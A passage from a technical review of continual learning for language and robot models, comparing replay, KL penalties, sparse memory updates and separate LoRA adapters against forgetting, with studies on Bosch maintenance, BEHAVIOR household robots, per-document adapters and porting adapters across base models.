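| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With KL penalty of 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With web text and penalty of 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With web text and penalty of 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, training a small adapter lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on general tests to slightly below that of the untrained 1.5-billion one. Web text alone prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The stronger penalty prevented nearly all of it, but the model learned somewhat less.

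Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay but, unlike Marek and colleagues, found the examples too similar to each other to help much. The prompts may explain the different results, since Llama produced anything from medical abstracts to Python code when given only a start marker. Neither study repeats the other's method closely enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Model size, spare capacity and replay

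Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no capacity left for new information. Marek and colleagues estimate that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They trained one model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then taught both more Spanish with the KL penalty. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was nearly full, so any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Some small commercial models are also trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. New weights for each task would add capacity to such models, though the study did not test this.

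When Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite with plain LoRA training, where the drop in general ability rose from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. However, they chose the learning rate using the 3-billion-parameter model, and it may have been too high for the larger ones. Most of the models in Marek and colleagues' study had at most 46 million parameters, so the two results may apply to different situations.

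The learning rate also affects how much replay helps. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, lowering the rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more training steps. With replay, the model could train quickly at a high rate and forget little.

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared using extra computation for replay with using it to train a larger model. They trained models on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. If a share α of every batch is old text, each new token requires 1/(1 − α) times as much computation as it would without replay, which is 1.33 times for 25% replay and twice for 50%. A model with 560 million parameters and 50% replay therefore takes about as much computation to train as one with 1 billion parameters and no replay.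 The two models' final losses over the three languages were also close, but the smaller model takes less computation to run.

The researchers fitted curves to results from models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters. They concluded that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that a larger model is a better use of it than going from 25% to 50% replay. They kept all the old text on disk, so the result doesn't apply where developers have to delete it. Most of the experiments used three languages in one fixed order.

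Adding a method called Reptile improved the results with almost no overhead. Every 500 batches, it moves the weights back nine-tenths of the way to where they were 500 batches earlier, which favours updates that help several batches at once. With 25% replay, Reptile raised the 560-million-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 67.5, about the same as training on all three languages together (67.3).

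### Updating a few slots of a shared memory

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, keep one shared model but change very little of it at a time. They replace one feed-forward layer with a memory of a million slots, from which each token reads only 128. For each batch of new text, training updates the 500 slots with the highest scores on

(slot's share of the batch's reads) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1)),

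where N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every background batch uses scores zero, because it probably serves some general purpose such as grammar. A slot that supplies 0.1% of the new batch's reads and appears in ten background batches scores 0.0045, so training may change it.

"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" taught models with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated factual questions. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after training a single LoRA adapter. It fell by only 11% with sparse memory updates, which change only selected slots in a memory layer, and the models learned the new facts at least as well. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than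 updating only the selected ones.

The main comparison uses AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but plain gradient descent for the memory layer. The researchers report that the memory layer also forgot less than the other two when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than they had with AdamW, but also learned less. The method needs a model with a built-in memory layer, and the researchers tested it only on learning facts.

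This method is close to parameter isolation, but it doesn't reserve slots for particular facts. The background counts stay fixed, so they protect the model's general knowledge but not newly learned facts, whose slots later training may overwrite.

### A shared adapter that collapses

*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one successful run can be misleading, so the results so far may not mean that a single LoRA adapter is safe with a little care. The paper studies Janus-Pro-7B, which uses largely the same weights to answer questions about images and to generate them. Its main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

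Training an adapter on Welsh text lowered the model's Welsh perplexity from 40.7 to 9.6 and damaged none of the other abilities tested. Training a fresh adapter on an anime image style left English text almost unchanged. However, training the same adapter on Welsh, then anime images, then medical text caused problems.

| After training on | Welsh perplexity | General English perplexity |
|---|---|---|
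| Nothing (base model) | 40.7 | 13.7 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| Anime images | 4,634 | 230 |
| Medical text | 40.8 | 12.1 |

After the image training, the model could draw in the new style but answered an English prompt with only blank space. Training on medical text repaired its English, but its Welsh returned only to the base model's level. When medicine came first and Welsh last, the image training did even more damage, though the model still kept some of its medical learning at the end.

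The image training placed no constraint on the model's text predictions. When Colasurdo and colleagues added a KL penalty that held those predictions close to the base model's, English perplexity stayed at 13.5 and the model learned the image style just as well. Welsh perplexity still rose to 169, because the base model had learned hardly any Welsh to preserve. Marek and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by copying the model again before each task, but they did not test across modalities. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth also reduced the damage, but Welsh perplexity reached 669.

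Task similarity may help explain why this adapter collapsed and the robot's did not. All five spatial tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiment involved picking up the same black bowl and putting it on a plate, while Welsh articles and anime pictures have almost nothing in common. But the two studies also differ in training signal, and neither varied similarity on its own. Colasurdo and colleagues always put the image task in the middle, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from the change of modality and how much from training the same adapter repeatedly. They used one base model and ran most of the experiments once.

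They did not test a system with one adapter per task either, but their single-task runs show roughly what it would achieve. An adapter trained only on Welsh reached a perplexity of 9.6, and one trained only on medicine reached 8.7, the same as the shared adapter reached when medicine came last in the chain. These adapters would have kept those scores if they had been frozen separately and loaded for the right inputs. The shared adapter's extra training brought no gain to offset what it forgot.

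## Separate adapters in applied systems

Developers have built systems with separate weights for factories, household robots and company documents. To show that separation prevented forgetting, they would have to train on the categories in sequence, retest the old ones, and train a shared model on the same data for comparison. Suppose a system with one adapter per category still scores 90% on its first category after a year. A shared adapter might have fallen to 60% by then, or it might have barely dropped, like the simulated robot's shared adapter. Developers who tested only the separate adapters couldn't tell which would have happened.

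### Product configurations at Bosch

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) did compare separate models with continual learning, and its results favoured continual learning. The study used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly, and older configurations stay in production while new ones arrive. The problem is domain-incremental because the model makes the same kind of prediction for every configuration.

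The baselines included a separate model for each configuration, which is full isolation and can't forget. Compared with the baselines, continual learning methods still predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. That figure covers the baselines as a group, so the advantage over separate models may be larger or smaller. The study also combines continual learning with robust optimisation, which aims for results that hold up under unfavourable conditions, and some of the saving may come from that.

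Too little data per model is a more likely reason for the separate models' worse results than wrong selection, which is unlikely because a factory normally knows which product a machine is making. Suppose a model has to estimate one number for each configuration, such as the hours until a part wears out, from 20 past failures. If single measurements have a variance of 100, a separate estimate has an expected squared error of 100 / 20 = 5. Pooling all 25 configurations gives 500 failures and reduces the error from measurement variance to 100 / 500 = 0.2, but adds the squared difference between each configuration's true value and the average across configurations.

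| Failures per configuration | Average squared difference between configurations | Error, separate estimates | Error, one pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 |

A shared model performs better in the first row, where the configurations are similar and data is scarce, but separate models perform better if the configurations differ more or each has more data. A new configuration starts with hardly any recorded failures, so a separate model for it would perform worst just after launch.

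This explanation is only plausible, and it applies less to adapters, which share a pretrained base model. For factory sensors, though, a suitable base model may not exist.

### Robot skills in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested simulated robots on 100 household tasks, such as loading a car or cooking cabbage. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed team's system. The system is built on Cosmos 3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model that predicts the robot's movements and what its cameras will see next. The team fine-tuned this model on 200 demonstrations of each task and then added two sets of LoRA adapters.

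The first set has 17 adapters, each for a group of five or six tasks. The team put tasks that start in the same room into different groups, whereas most systems group similar tasks together. Two tasks that start in the same kitchen look identical to the robot at first but need different actions, and a shared adapter might confuse them. Seventeen tasks start in one kitchen, so the team needed at least 17 groups.

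The second set has four adapters, for picking, placing, opening and closing, each trained on segments of the relevant skill from many tasks. A progress estimator chooses between them during a task. It uses the task's identity, eight recent camera images and 32 recent readings of the robot's own position and movement to predict whether the robot is navigating or handling something, and which skill the robot is using. If the skill is one of the four, the matching adapter replaces whatever the system was using for that task.

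The table shows average scores on the public test instances. The Q-score measures how much of each task's goal the robot achieved.

| System | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, fine-tuned on all tasks | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| With task-group adapters | 0.494 | 26.9% |
| With the best route for each task, and skill adapters | 0.581 | 38.1% |

He, Ye and colleagues report no ablation that isolates the skill adapters, and they acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate every component. Before the last evaluation, they also chose the best-performing route for each task from earlier tests, and they give no score for the same routes without skill adapters. Selecting on past results can make a large difference. When they took the best past result for each task, the Q-score rose from the final system's 0.613 to 0.738.

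A comparison is available for the task-group adapters, with the execution settings and simulator version held fixed. The adapters raised the Q-score in 14 groups and lowered it in three. The largest gain was from 0.348 to 0.583, and the largest loss was from 0.362 to 0.276. The system can run without the adapter on tasks where it lowers the score.

But this comparison doesn't show that separation caused the gain, because the adapters also brought extra training. Based on the batch sizes and step counts, I estimate that the base model saw about 2.3 million training examples per task on average, and that a group's adapter then trained on about 2.6 million more for each of its six tasks. Some of the extra examples came from another team's successful robot runs. The team that trained the adapters expects that longer training would have improved the base model too. The right control would have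 been one shared adapter trained with the same extra data and computation.

The system also provides no evidence on forgetting, because the demonstrations for all 100 tasks were available from the start and training never had to proceed without the data for an earlier task. The team used separate adapters to specialise the robot's behaviour, which can be useful even when there is no risk of forgetting.

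### One adapter for each document

In *Microfitting*, Ryan, Devine and colleagues (2026) treat each document as its own category and store a separate rank-16 LoRA adapter for it. Their system answers questions about company policies, plans, specifications and tables using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a frozen model with 284 billion parameters. Each request identifies the document, so the system does not need a router to select the adapter.

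The document also stays in the prompt, so the adapter is there mainly to help the model use the text, for instance to compare deadlines or subtract one fee from another, and less to memorise it. Another process writes 40 practice questions with answers for each document. A hypernetwork, a network that reads a document and outputs the weights of an adapter, produces the adapters. For each batch of ten documents, the system trains a temporary copy of the hypernetwork on the questions and answers for all ten, saves one adapter per document, and discards the copy.

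The documents thus share learning during training and become separate afterwards. In an early test on two documents, average accuracy was 69.7% when each trained alone and 83.5% when they trained in a batch of ten. (With the same number of questions per document, one pass over ten documents also means ten times as many training steps, which may explain part of the difference.)

The main test used three batches of ten new documents, with 200 questions per batch. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 63.5% on the first batch, from 48.0% to 66.0% on the second, and from 51.0% to 70.5% on the third. Between batches, the system used the earlier results to revise its instructions for writing practice questions.

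In a separate study, the adapters helped most when a question involved few items. With one to three items, accuracy rose from 42% to 80%. With 11 to 15 items, it rose only from 32% to 42%, and the model failed 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. So an adapter can cause errors on its own document even when nothing has overwritten it.

All these comparisons are with the unadapted model with its reasoning mode switched off. A model that reasons before answering might need the adapters less. More importantly for isolation, Ryan and colleagues did not systematically test one shared adapter for all the documents, or an unrelated document's adapter. Their control experiments suggest that some of the gain comes from learning the general kind of task, which a shared adapter could also learn.

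They did not measure retention after adding more documents either. Isolation protects the old answers by design, but their results do not show how much a shared adapter would have forgotten, or whether the old adapters would still suit users whose questions had changed. The documents were short, at 2,200 to 4,000 tokens, and each condition had one training seed.

### Deleting and restoring single adapters

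Separate adapters make updates easier to control. If a company revises its travel policy, it can train a new adapter for that document and leave the others unchanged. If the new adapter is worse, the company can reload the previous one. With shared weights, restoring an old checkpoint also discards everything the model has learned since. Suppose a hospital trains one shared adapter on faulty oncology notes in March and on cardiology notes in April. Restoring February's version undoes the faulty training but also loses the cardiology training. With separate adapters, the hospital can restore February's oncology adapter and keep the cardiology one.

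A developer generally has to retrain a model without a document to remove that document's influence from shared weights exactly. With Microfitting, the company can instead delete the adapter and the document, and later answers will use neither. This is useful when a contract expires or a client withdraws permission to use its data.

However, deleting the file may not remove everything the system learned from the document. The document's practice questions also changed the temporary hypernetwork that produced the other nine adapters in the batch, so those adapters may contain traces of it. The revised instructions for writing questions may also contain traces. To remove those in the adapters, the company would have to rebuild all nine without the deleted document. Ryan and colleagues describe independent deletion and replacement as properties of the design, but they did not test whether information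 from a deleted document remained elsewhere.

In other designs, the modules depend more on one another. Later columns in a progressive network take the outputs of earlier columns as input, so deleting an early column would damage the later ones. An adapter that started as a copy of another still contains part of what the first one learned. Exact deletion is simple only if the developer trained each adapter independently or recorded which adapters influenced which.

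Deleting an adapter also leaves the base model unchanged. If a document used to train the adapter was also in the pretraining data, the base model may still retain some of its contents.

### When the base model changes

A stored adapter stops fitting a new base model partly because the new weights need a different correction, as in the one-weight model. The adapter's input x also changes, because it comes from earlier layers. Suppose a layer's input was 3 in the old model, so an adapter with BA = −1 subtracted 3. If the new model represents the same information as 6, the same adapter subtracts 6.

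In the version 26 operating systems, developers could train their own LoRA adapters for Apple's on-device language model. According to Apple's documentation, each version of the training toolkit matches a particular range of operating-system versions, and "you must train an adapter for each version of the toolkit". An app with five adapters that supports three toolkit versions would need 15 training runs. When a developer asked for a version 27 toolkit in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply was that Apple would no longer support adapters from that version on.

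Retraining is manageable if the data still exists. Microfitting keeps its documents, so it can rebuild every adapter. Training ten adapters takes 16.8 minutes on two workstation GPUs. At that rate, training adapters for 10,000 documents would take nearly 12 days. Writing the questions and refitting the hypernetwork to the new base model would take additional time. Ryan and colleagues mention internal demonstrations of such a refit but give no results.

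Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, try to reuse old adapters instead. They start with adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and move them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also handles images. They run the same text through both models and record the inputs to each layer. Linear regression then finds a matrix T that approximately converts new inputs into old ones:

x_old ≈ T x_new.

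The old adapter's correction BAx_old is then approximately B(AT)x_new, so AT can replace A. In the one-number example, T is 0.5, and the adapter again subtracts 3. The calculation of T depends only on the two models, so one set of matrices works for every adapter.

T doesn't account for changes in the correction that the new model needs, so GRAFT also trains the converted adapter on data from a new task. For each of ten text tasks, the system picked the most relevant available adapter by comparing written descriptions. Average accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from random weights, a gain of 1.17 points before rounding (95% interval 0.11 to 2.23). The gain was 4.6 points on the task of judging whether a story contains the answer to a question, and averaged 0.8 points on the other nine.

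Most of that small gain may not come from the conversion. In one task order, copying the old adapter without T scored 83.00%, and converting it first scored 83.66%. Dinh and colleagues varied the task order but not the random seed, so the 0.66-point difference could be due to chance. They also chose tasks for which the library already contained a related adapter.

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 are unusually easy to connect because Qwen2.5-VL was developed from Qwen2.5, and the two split text into the same tokens and have matching language layers. A model from another family might differ in both, and the method would first need a way to match the tokens and layers.

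GRAFT's test measures whether an old adapter is a good starting point for learning a new task. After a base-model upgrade, however, a developer needs the adapter to keep performing its old task, and may have deleted the data used to train it. Dinh and colleagues did not test the converted adapters on their original tasks or claim that the method preserves performance on those tasks.
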